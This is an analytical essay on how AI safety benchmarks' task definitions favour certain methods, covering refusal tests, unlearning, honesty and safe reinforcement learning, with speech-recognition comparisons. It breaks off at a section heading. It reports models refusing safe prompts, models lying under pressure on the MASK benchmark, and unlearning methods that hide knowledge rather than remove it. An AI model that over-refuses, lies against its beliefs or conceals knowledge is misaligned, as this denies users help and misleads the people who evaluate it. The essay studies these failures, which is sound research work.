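# How the task definitions of AI safety benchmarks favour particular methods, with evidence from speech recognition

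## What a benchmark decides before any method is tried

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of test cases, with rules of entry and a score, that researchers use to compare methods or models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as data and a metric that together represent a task and that a research community has adopted as its common way of comparing methods. Researchers call the model with the best score "state of the art". AI safety benchmarks measure harmful behaviour in the same way. A typical one measures how often a language model helps with a request it should refuse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks.

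The practice of comparing methods on shared benchmarks comes largely from speech recognition and machine translation. From the mid-1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Every competitor gets the same training data and attempts the same task, and a referee scores the results. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. The framework is good at settling which method does better on a task, but someone has to define the task first, and that definition can determine which method wins.

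### Five choices in one small test

A benchmark's designers fix five things in advance: a success criterion, a domain, the access that methods get, a score and a baseline. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is small enough to show all five. It has 100 short English prompts that nearly any chatbot should refuse, twenty in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. The researchers gave the prompts to 15 language models, and three trained annotators labelled every answer as safe or unsafe.

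SimpleSafetyTests counts any answer that is not unsafe as a success, whether it is a curt refusal or detailed advice on where to find help. A model that refuses everything would therefore get a perfect score. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) noted that such a model would be harmless but useless, and they wrote 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how best to gut a fish. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of these, and OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. On SimpleSafetyTests, a smaller Llama2 had given no unsafe answers and GPT-4 had given one. Training a model to refuse more is therefore rewarded by SimpleSafetyTests but penalised by XSTest's safe prompts.

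The domain is the range of situations from which the test cases come. Every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is a single message that states its purpose openly, so a crude filter that blocks messages containing "bomb" or "black market" might do rather well. These single-message prompts can't test whether a method notices a harmful plan spread over ten polite messages. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a perfect result means only that the testers found no risk. This narrowness is common, as 81% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only known risks that the designers defined beforehand.

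Access covers the data, model internals, tools and side information that a method may use. Vidgen and colleagues ran each model twice, first bare and then with a short system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message) telling it to avoid harmful content. Three of the models came out like this:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no system prompt | Unsafe answers, safety prompt |
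|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β | 36% | 17% |
| Mistral | 49% | 10% |
| Wizard-Mega | 50% | 15% |

Zephyr-β is the safest of the three models without the safety prompt and the least safe with it. This reversal is only suggestive, because Zephyr-β and Mistral differ by seven answers in a hundred when given the prompt, Mistral's own developers wrote the prompt, and the paper gives Mistral's rate without it as 49% in one place and 46% in another. Still, the run without the prompt excludes any developer whose safety method consists of good instructions. Neither run allows a filter that checks the answer before the user sees it, although many developers rely on one.

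The score is the percentage of answers labelled unsafe. Every unsafe answer has the same weight, so encouraging someone to start a Ponzi scheme counts as much against a model as explaining how to build a bomb. Such pass/fail rates are the main or only measure in 79% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review. The score also depends on the judge that labels the answers. The three human annotators all agreed on 92% of answers, but when Vidgen and colleagues tested five automatic judges against the human labels, the widely used Perspective API was 72% accurate and a purpose-written GPT-4 prompt was 89% accurate. A judge with 72% accuracy could easily change the ranking of models whose scores differ by a few points.

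The last choice is the baseline, the result a method has to beat. The four-sentence safety prompt cuts Mistral's unsafe answers by more than 35 percentage points. It does nothing for Llama2 or Claude 2.1, which gave no unsafe answers without it, and it makes Dolly v2 slightly worse (69% to 73%). The prompt's measured benefit therefore depends on which model the tester chooses. Baselines also rise over the years as developers adapt their models to the tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests and two similar sets among the models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, which leaves a new safety method almost no room to show a gain.

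### What the score is supposed to measure

Whether these choices matter depends on what people conclude from the score. In measurement research, the property a test is meant to capture is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that property. Raji and colleagues ask how well a benchmark's data and metric represent the task in the researchers' claim. They mainly criticise claims of generality. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, was presented as a test of general language understanding, but Raji and colleagues see such collections mostly as samples of convenience, built from what was easily available and without a theory of the ability being tested.

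Stewart and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the construct must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. They applied it to HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests lay behind the answers, a statistical model that gives each AI model one number for that tendency, and each prompt its own difficulty, should predict which AI models pass which prompts about as well as a more complicated one. But on held-out answers, the best one-number version did worse, with a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

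HarmBench's single score combines different kinds of request, so a method can raise it by addressing only one kind. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 398 prompts that Stewart and colleagues analysed. A filter that blocks copyrighted text could in principle raise a model's refusal rate by up to 25 percentage points without making the model any more likely to refuse help with a chemical weapon.

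### Method bias, legitimate preference and noise

A benchmark has method bias when it ranks one method above another because of a design choice that the conclusion drawn from it does not mention. To test for this bias, one can change a design choice that the conclusion does not mention, keep everything else the same, and rank the methods again. If the order changes by more than chance would explain, the first ranking depended partly on that choice. For example, the conclusion "Zephyr-β is safer than Mistral" does not mention system prompts, and adding one appears to overturn it. The second result gives no reason to doubt the narrower claim that Zephyr-β is safer than Mistral when neither has a safety prompt.

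A method's advantage on a benchmark can also be deserved. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve working out how two or more pieces of text relate, for instance whether one sentence contradicts another. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that this form suits the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, because it can read both texts together and relate the words of one to the words of the other. The Transformer is the better tool for detecting contradictions between sentences, so ranking it first for that purpose is legitimate. The same ranking is suspect as evidence that Transformers understand language better in general, because it partly reflects the form of the tasks. The paper adds that reading texts jointly is often infeasible at large scale, so the advantage may not carry over even to some uses that involve pairs of texts.

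Defensible choices in a benchmark's design and analysis can change which method ranks first. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a completed comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, using all 288 combinations of nine selections of data sets, two performance measures, four treatments of failed runs and four ways of aggregating the results. Eight of the 13 methods came first under at least one combination, and four more reached second place. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, reached third even though it uses no information about the individual patient. The ranking was still not arbitrary, since a method called Clinical Only finished first or second in about half of the combinations.

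The choice of performance measure and data sets changed the methods' ranks most. One of the two measures depends only on whether a method orders patients correctly by risk, while the other also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. A doctor who only needs to know which patients are at greatest risk has good reason to prefer the first measure, and for that doctor the resulting change in the methods' ranking is not a bias. The change in ranking becomes a bias when the published conclusion is simply that method A predicts survival better than method B.

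Rankings can also change by chance. Two equally good models can swap places when their developers retrain them from different random starting points, so a changed order proves little until someone has measured how much scores vary from one training run to the next.

### The Benchmark Lottery and SuperGLUE

This caution applies to the best-known demonstration that the choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first. SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, averages a model's results on eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models and recomputed the average for every subset of the tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orders for the top three or the top five places. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, the Universal Transformer led on the pronoun task alone, a mixture-of-experts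 model led on the word-sense task alone, and the Switch Transformer led on all eight together.

The 55 models were closely related. They came from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which rebuilt dozens of published Transformer variants in one code base and concluded that most brought no meaningful improvement. The five best SuperGLUE averages in that paper lie within 0.81 points of each other. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) trained a baseline of similar design and size ten times from scratch, and the baseline's SuperGLUE average had a standard deviation of 0.416 points. Scores on individual tasks vary more. CommitmentBank, one of the eight tasks, has only 56 validation examples, and the baseline's F1 score on it (a measure of classification accuracy)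 had a standard deviation of more than three points. A three-point change on one task shifts a four-task average by 0.75 points, which is nearly the gap between first and fifth place. Some of those six winners, perhaps most, may owe their place to luck in training.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a baseline three times to measure the noise, then compared 20 newer Transformer variants with it. Eight variants were indistinguishable from the baseline. Six looked better, but only two of these improvements survived a correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those two variants then failed to train at a larger size.

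In the same study, one variant, Sigmoid Attention, had a validation loss (the error in predicting text) only 2.4% above the baseline's, so a ranking by loss would have placed it close behind. But its average score on 12 question-answering and reasoning tests was 16 percentage points below the baseline's. That gap is far too large to be noise, since the baseline's standard deviation was about 0.2 points. Dehghani and colleagues provide further evidence from models that differ more from one another. They ranked 32 image models, which varied in architecture, size and training data, on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, and twelve of the models won at least one task.

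Newer benchmarks show how much the effect varies. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain-imaging signals, compares the ranking from all its tasks with rankings from random subsets of them, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With five tasks, the median correlation was 0.92, and 95% of the subsets fell between 0.67 and 0.99. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 16 AI agent systems and reports values from 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the benchmark. It used the tasks that best matched the full result, which raised these values.

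Adding tasks can correct a benchmark's bias only if the new tasks provide independent evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to the state of the art, argues that tasks in one benchmark tend to share data sources and design choices. If all eight tasks have the form that suits Transformers, adding eight more of the same form will make the ranking more stable but no less biased.

The SuperGLUE result is good evidence that task selection can decide between close competitors, but weaker evidence about how often it decides between methods that really differ. Task selection did not make poor methods rank highly in the smaller comparison, where three of the weaker designs never reached the top five on any of the task combinations shown. A change in ranking also doesn't show which kind of method a task favours. That requires connecting the form of the task with how the method works, as Dehghani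 and colleagues did for GLUE.

### How speech researchers measure the difficulty of a test

That connection is easier to see in speech recognition, because researchers there measure the difficulty of a test separately from the quality of the system. A classical recogniser has two parts. The acoustic model estimates how likely a sound signal S would be if the speaker had said the words W, written P(S|W). The language model estimates how likely anyone is to say W, written P(W), without using the audio. The recogniser searches for the words that maximise P(S|W) × P(W). Its vocabulary is the list of words it can output.

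The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a hotel guest says "please call the front desk and ask for a towel", and the system transcribes this as "so please call a front desk and ask for towel". It has inserted "so", replaced "the" with "a" and dropped the "a" before "towel". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30%. WER can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough extra words, and it counts a missing "a" the same as a missing "not".

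Two numbers describe how hard the domain is. The branching factor is the average number of words that the test's grammar allows next, a natural measure for systems with explicit grammars like those of the speech project that ARPA, as DARPA was first called, began in 1971. If a caller may say any of ten digits at every point, the branching factor is 10. Perplexity also takes into account that some words are likelier than others. It is the number of equally likely next words that would leave a language model as uncertain as it is on the test text:

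perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the test text, and H is the language model's average uncertainty per word, in bits. With ten equally likely digits, H = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and the perplexity is 2^3.32 = 10, the same as the branching factor. If callers instead say "zero" half the time and the other nine digits equally often the rest of the time, and the language model reflects these frequencies, H drops to about 2.58 bits and the perplexity to 6. The grammar still allows ten words, so the branching factor is still 10, but the recognition task is easier.

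Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports an experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen that shows how much easier a language model can make speech recognition. They kept the acoustic model, the training material and the test recordings the same and changed only the language model. The recordings were of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words.

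| Language model | Perplexity | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the two preceding words | 58 | 5.1% |
| Uses one preceding word | 110 | 7.4% |
| Uses word frequencies only | 742 | 32.8% |
| None | 4,987 | 69.2% |

The system's acoustic modelling did not change between the first row and the last. A benchmark of predictable newspaper sentences therefore gives a large advantage to any method with a good language model, and Lee suspected that this had led the whole field to neglect better ways to model the sound itself. His evidence included a 1978 study in which people had an error rate of 2.3% on isolated words from a vocabulary of more than 26,000. Language Log takes this as a sign of how well people can do with little help from context. The comparison is loose because isolated words are easier than running speech. Language Log also concedes, in an update to the post, that the way recognisers weight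 the language model against the acoustic model makes the experiment a poor comparison between machines and people.

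## Stating the task: what counts as safe behaviour

If a classical speech recogniser's vocabulary is "yes" and "no" and the caller coughs, it outputs whichever word fits the cough better. This follows from how researchers stated the task. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker said W, given the sound S, is

P(W|S) = P(S|W) × P(W) / P(S)

P(S), the overall probability of the sound, is the same for every candidate W, so a system that only has to pick the best candidate can ignore it. A system that must also reject coughs and unknown words needs P(S), or some other model of everything outside the vocabulary. Work on such a model does not raise the score on a test where every input is a vocabulary word.

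Hermansky and Morgan (2003) observed in *Show What You Know* that the main task in speech recognition had always been to recognise one item from a closed set, though some researchers worked on word spotting (finding chosen words in unrestricted speech), where rejecting everything else is critical. They asked how the field might look if rejection had been a key issue since the early 1950s. They gave no answer, and the field's history can't be repeated to find one. AI safety offers more direct evidence because researchers have tested similar methods under competing definitions of success.

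### Refusing, complying and answering in part

Developers have traditionally trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests and comply with the rest. Let harmful(x) be 1 if request x is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let refuse(x) be 1 if the model refuses. The model succeeds when

refuse(x) = harmful(x)

Under this definition, the request alone determines the right response. Any method that gets better at recognising harmful requests will score well, whether it retrains the model or puts a filter in front of it. The definition has no category for partial answers. If someone asks how car thieves operate, a general overview without usable instructions is neither a refusal nor full compliance.

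*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's move away from this definition. It compares two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, so the information could do the same harm in both cases. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opens by asking how to light the material.

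OpenAI's replacement, called safe completion, rewards the model according to what its answer contains:

r = h × s

Here s is the safety of the answer, from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and h is its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or offering a safer alternative. Suppose dangerous instructions get h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

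To compare the two approaches, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a reasoning model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had another model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and openly malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime. A benchmark made up of openly malicious requests, like SimpleSafetyTests, would therefore probably have shown no safety gain.

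The helpfulness results need more caution because the grading rules favour safe completion. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 by definition, while a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model trained to refuse curtly could hardly have done well.

Human reviewers are a better check, because they used their own judgement and never saw OpenAI's content policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. The grading scale therefore does not fully explain the advantage in helpfulness, although OpenAI designed both the method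 and the study.

The severity of the remaining failures also matters under the new definition, whereas a refuse-or-comply score counts a vague hint and a complete recipe as the same failure. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completion. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. In the controlled pair, the two versions were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

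The user's intent still matters when safety is judged by the answer's content. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, the model should refuse when a user announces a plan to hurt people, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, but changes the model's internal activations so that its refusals give reasons and offer constructive alternatives. A benchmark that scores only whether the model refuses or complies can't distinguish these refusals from curt ones, so it would show no benefit from the method.

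### Forgetting and hiding

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, turned this into a measurable task with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need, without being dangerous itself. If θ stands for the model's original weights and θ′ for its weights after unlearning, the task is to

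minimise accuracy on WMDP(θ′) while keeping accuracy on MMLU(θ′) close to that of MMLU(θ)

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Li and colleagues compared their own method, CUT, with three earlier ones on a model called Zephyr-7B:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
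| None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |

CUT trains the model so that hazardous text produces internal activations closer to those of a novice in the subject, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. It easily outperforms the other methods under the benchmark's definition. Later studies usually test its successor, RMU, which instead pushes the activations on hazardous text in a random direction.

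A method can satisfy this definition without removing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while the model is running and changes none of its weights. This lowers the model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, with less than a point lost on MMLU. Redirection may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights could leave it out.

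Refusal training gets no credit on WMDP because the scoring uses only which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. A model that would decline to answer in conversation still fails if that letter is the right one. The definition also starts from a finished model, so it does not obviously cover keeping the dangerous texts out of the training data.

Li and colleagues made this choice because they were mainly concerned with attackers who use a model through a company's interface and see only its outputs. They also tested whether the knowledge was still hidden in the model. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of the CUT model recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. An automated attack on two sample questions failed after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. They took these results as a sign that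 CUT did more than mask the information.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a stricter definition. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has worked, the weights should look no different, apart from random variation in training, than they would if the true answer had been 1949.

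Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They split the facts that a model should have forgotten into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing one set doesn't help with guessing the other. Then they retrained the model on T and tested it on V. If the retrained model can answer questions about V, it must still have contained those facts. For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the model without unlearning had after the same retraining. This was true of all three methods tested, including RMU.

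One objection to such attacks is that retraining may teach the model the answers again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests do introduce substantial new information, and concluded that current tests can overstate or understate success. Separating T from V is meant to prevent retraining from teaching the model the answers it is tested on. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on randomly invented birthdays that it had never seen, and its accuracy on the held-out birthdays rose no higher than 31.2%. But they concede that such cleanly separated facts are hard to find, and that their method can't test whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

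The results also depended on which facts the model had to unlearn. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods worked much better, and less than 35% of the accuracy returned. A benchmark built on newly taught facts would have made those methods look far more thorough than they are on knowledge from the original training.

The clearest reversal of a ranking comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out texts on biological threats, and compared them with models that had seen everything and then received circuit breaking, a treatment that scrambles the internal processing of harmful text. The better method depended on the test:

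| Test of biological-threat knowledge | Better method |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, without questions that models could guess from the options | Circuit breaking |
| Each answer scored separately, without showing the other options | Data filtering |
| After further training on about 300 million tokens of related text | Data filtering |
| After further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | Data filtering |
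| With the answer supplied in the prompt | Circuit breaking |

Filtering and circuit breaking both reduce the knowledge that a user can get from the model. A filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge but can still use a dangerous passage that someone gives it. Circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use such a passage, but ordinary further training soon undoes this protection. Whether circuit breaking is the better safeguard therefore depends on whether the attacker supplies the passage or trains the model further. Combining the two methods gave better protection against several attacks, but no model withstood further training followed by a prompt containing the answer.

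O'Brien and colleagues also found that choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the original WMDP biology questions. A model can therefore score far above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology, and a method could in principle lower the score just by stopping the model from favouring long answers.

Replacing WMDP accuracy with resistance to retraining would create a different bias. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then tried to restore the lost knowledge. Accuracy on the WMDP questions recovered by 27 percentage points in the model treated with RMU and by 30 in the one treated with a variant called Adaptive-RMU. It hardly recovered in the model treated with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. But gradient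 ascent had wrecked that model's general abilities, so there was little left to restore. A test of resistance alone would therefore rank it above models that still worked.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, instead require a model to admit that it no longer knows something. They tested nine methods. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, a model treated with RMU invented a false description, and one treated with a gradient-ascent method produced repeated symbols. A model trained to say "I don't know" often did so but still did well on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that it was concealing knowledge.

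Gu and colleagues' most useful check was to add a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. Models treated with gradient ascent chose it often. To see whether the models were responding to the option's meaning or its position, they then replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When they shuffled the options, the gradient-ascent models' preference for "I don't know" fell towards chance. Their own method, ReVa, trains an RMU-treated model to decline questions about what it has forgotten, and it had the highest rate of refusals that survived a follow-up question. This is expected, because they designed ReVa to meet their definition, but an accuracy score alone would have given little reason to develop it.

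New methods are still judged by the original definition. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents its method as better than RMU because it gets lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy. *EvoMU* (2026) describes an automated search for new unlearning methods that calculates the WMDP forgetting score as one minus the accuracy on the biology questions. An automated search does not favour removing knowledge over hiding it if both give the same score.

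### True answers and honest answers

Developers have often tested honesty by asking factual questions and counting the correct answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) argues that such tests mostly measure knowledge. The paper distinguishes the truth T, the model's belief B and the model's statement S. The model is accurate when B = T. It lies when S ≠ B and it intends the listener to believe S.

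The poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that believes it was 14% and reports that figure is inaccurate but honest. A model that believes the correct figure but writes 5% in a press release because it was instructed to give good news has accurate beliefs but is lying. If testers asked both models for the rate in a neutral way and checked the answers against the true figure, the first model would fail and the second would pass.

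Whether language models have beliefs is debated, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition in which a belief is an answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to say otherwise. For each of about 1,500 cases, they put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement and separately asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. A second language model extracted the claim from each answer, and a program compared the claims. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, then by this definition the model had no belief on the matter and could not have lied.

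Measuring honesty by factual accuracy would make larger models look more honest, but on MASK they tended to be less honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with MASK's honesty score. Among the leading models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. The negative correlation does not show that scale causes lying, because developers also trained the models differently after the initial stage.

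Under the accuracy definition, a developer can improve a model's "honesty" by giving it more facts. MASK gives no credit for this, since a well-informed model can still contradict its beliefs under pressure, but it does reward methods that bring statements into line with beliefs. Ren and colleagues tried two such methods on the older Llama-2 models. A system prompt asking for honesty raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.8 on the 13-billion version. Training the model so that its internal activations resembled those it has when told to be honest raised the score by 6.6 and 13.1 points, so the better method differed between the two sizes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains from adjusting activations while the model runs, which raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score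 from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

MASK's definition favours some methods as well. Its honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies. A model that evades every awkward question would therefore get a perfect score, much as a model that refuses everything does on SimpleSafetyTests. Ren and colleagues also deliberately left misleading omissions out of the definition of lying, to keep it clear.

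MASK's individual verdicts are also open to some doubt. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of them. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a language model that read the whole conversation. The language model often reported lies in conversations that MASK had labelled honest, and when the researchers inspected cases by hand, they frequently agreed with the language model. They consider this a smaller problem for MASK's original purpose, comparing how often different models lie, than for testing a lie detector, which needs a correct label for each case.

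A high MASK score is also a poor guide to how well a model can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as impostors in a social deduction game. GPT-5 was among the more honest models on MASK but won about as often as the average impostor. The comparison had only one data point per model, so the researchers treated it as exploratory and did not claim that MASK predicts success in the game.

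### Maximising reward under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual way to make this safe is to add a second quantity, cost, and a limit on it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) sets out the framework, known as a constrained Markov decision process. With one cost, the agent looks for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

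maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ]

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, d is the limit, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. E is the average over many runs.

Most of the field's tests descend from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 and that Safety-Gymnasium later extended. In one task described in *Safe CoR* (2024), a robot has to reach a goal without entering any of eight hazard areas. The simulator gives the agent a cost signal, a number representing harm, so someone has already decided what counts as harm.

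This definition favours algorithms that are good at balancing two known quantities. Lagrangian methods, for instance, multiply the cost by a learned weight and subtract the result from the reward, increasing the weight when the agent exceeds the limit. The definition gives no advantage to a method that learns from human feedback what people consider harmful, or that stops to ask when it is unsure. It also doesn't reward caution about damage that nobody listed. For example, a robot that breaks a vase still satisfies the constraint if the designers assigned no cost to breaking vases.

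Even with a given cost function, what counts as safe depends on how the limit is defined. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) follows the original Safety Gym set-up, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot may spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard area and still count as safe. The limit also applies to the average cost across episodes. Ignoring discounting, a robot with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets the limit, while one with a cost of 26 in every episode does not. Someone who wants to avoid disasters would probably prefer the second robot.

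*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit from 25 to 0 on tasks in which a robot pushes a box past obstacles. Earlier methods either ran into the obstacles or got stuck before finishing. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also sets the limit to 0 and reports the probability that a method stays safe. It names a method best on reward only if that probability is at least 50%.

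Whether a method counts as safe can also depend on when the requirement applies. Many comparisons evaluate the policy at the end of training, but a real robot can do damage while it is still learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) lists cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps, among the measures that existing benchmarks use. The log-barrier paper required safety throughout training, and its own algorithm was the only one in the comparison that achieved it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its method respected a strict constraint, while the methods it was compared with broke theirs in most episodes.

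In each of these comparisons, the researchers who changed the definition also proposed a method designed for the new one. Their results are good evidence that the limit and its timing affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that any one of the new methods is better overall. All the researchers also kept the cost function, so none of them tested how the methods would compare if the agent had to find out for itself what counts as harm.

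### The case for narrow definitions

Narrow task definitions make results easier to reproduce and compare. Before WMDP, most tests of dangerous knowledge were private and covered only a few specific risks, so outside researchers could not repeat them or use them to compare methods. Li and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because anyone can score them automatically and repeat the test. Safety Gym similarly provides a cost function, so laboratories can compare algorithms without first agreeing on what counts as harm.

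Critics of WMDP also relied on it. Deeb and Roger used a version of its question set with overlapping questions removed, and O'Brien and colleagues selected the 868 biology questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The shared questions and the precise claim about what a low score meant made it much easier to show that the claim was too strong.

Broader definitions can be impractical. The ideal test of unlearning would compare the model with one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that this is computationally infeasible for modern language models, so researchers rely on substitutes. It also notes that studies are difficult to compare because they lack a common standard. Replacing one narrow test with several incompatible ones would add to that difficulty.

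A vague definition is worse than a narrow one, because if a benchmark claims to measure "harmlessness" and never defines it, nobody can tell whether it favours a method unfairly. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues summarise a review of more than 400 AI benchmarks and report that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they meant to measure. They recommend combining several precisely defined benchmarks to support a larger claim. Deeb and Roger ask anyone who proposes an unlearning method to say whether it is supposed to remove information or only make it harder to access.

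## Choosing the domain size: the ARPA speech project of 1971 to 1976

Domain size is the number of distinct situations, inputs or outputs a method must handle in a test. A small domain can make a hard problem approachable, but it can also favour methods that work only while the domain stays small. Speech researchers had to choose a domain size in 1971, when ARPA began a five-year project to build machines that understand spoken sentences. The most successful system, Harpy, met the project's goals by storing every sentence a user was allowed to say in one large network. Decades later, researchers still disagreed about whether Harpy had brought the field closer to general speech recognition.

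### The goals of 1971

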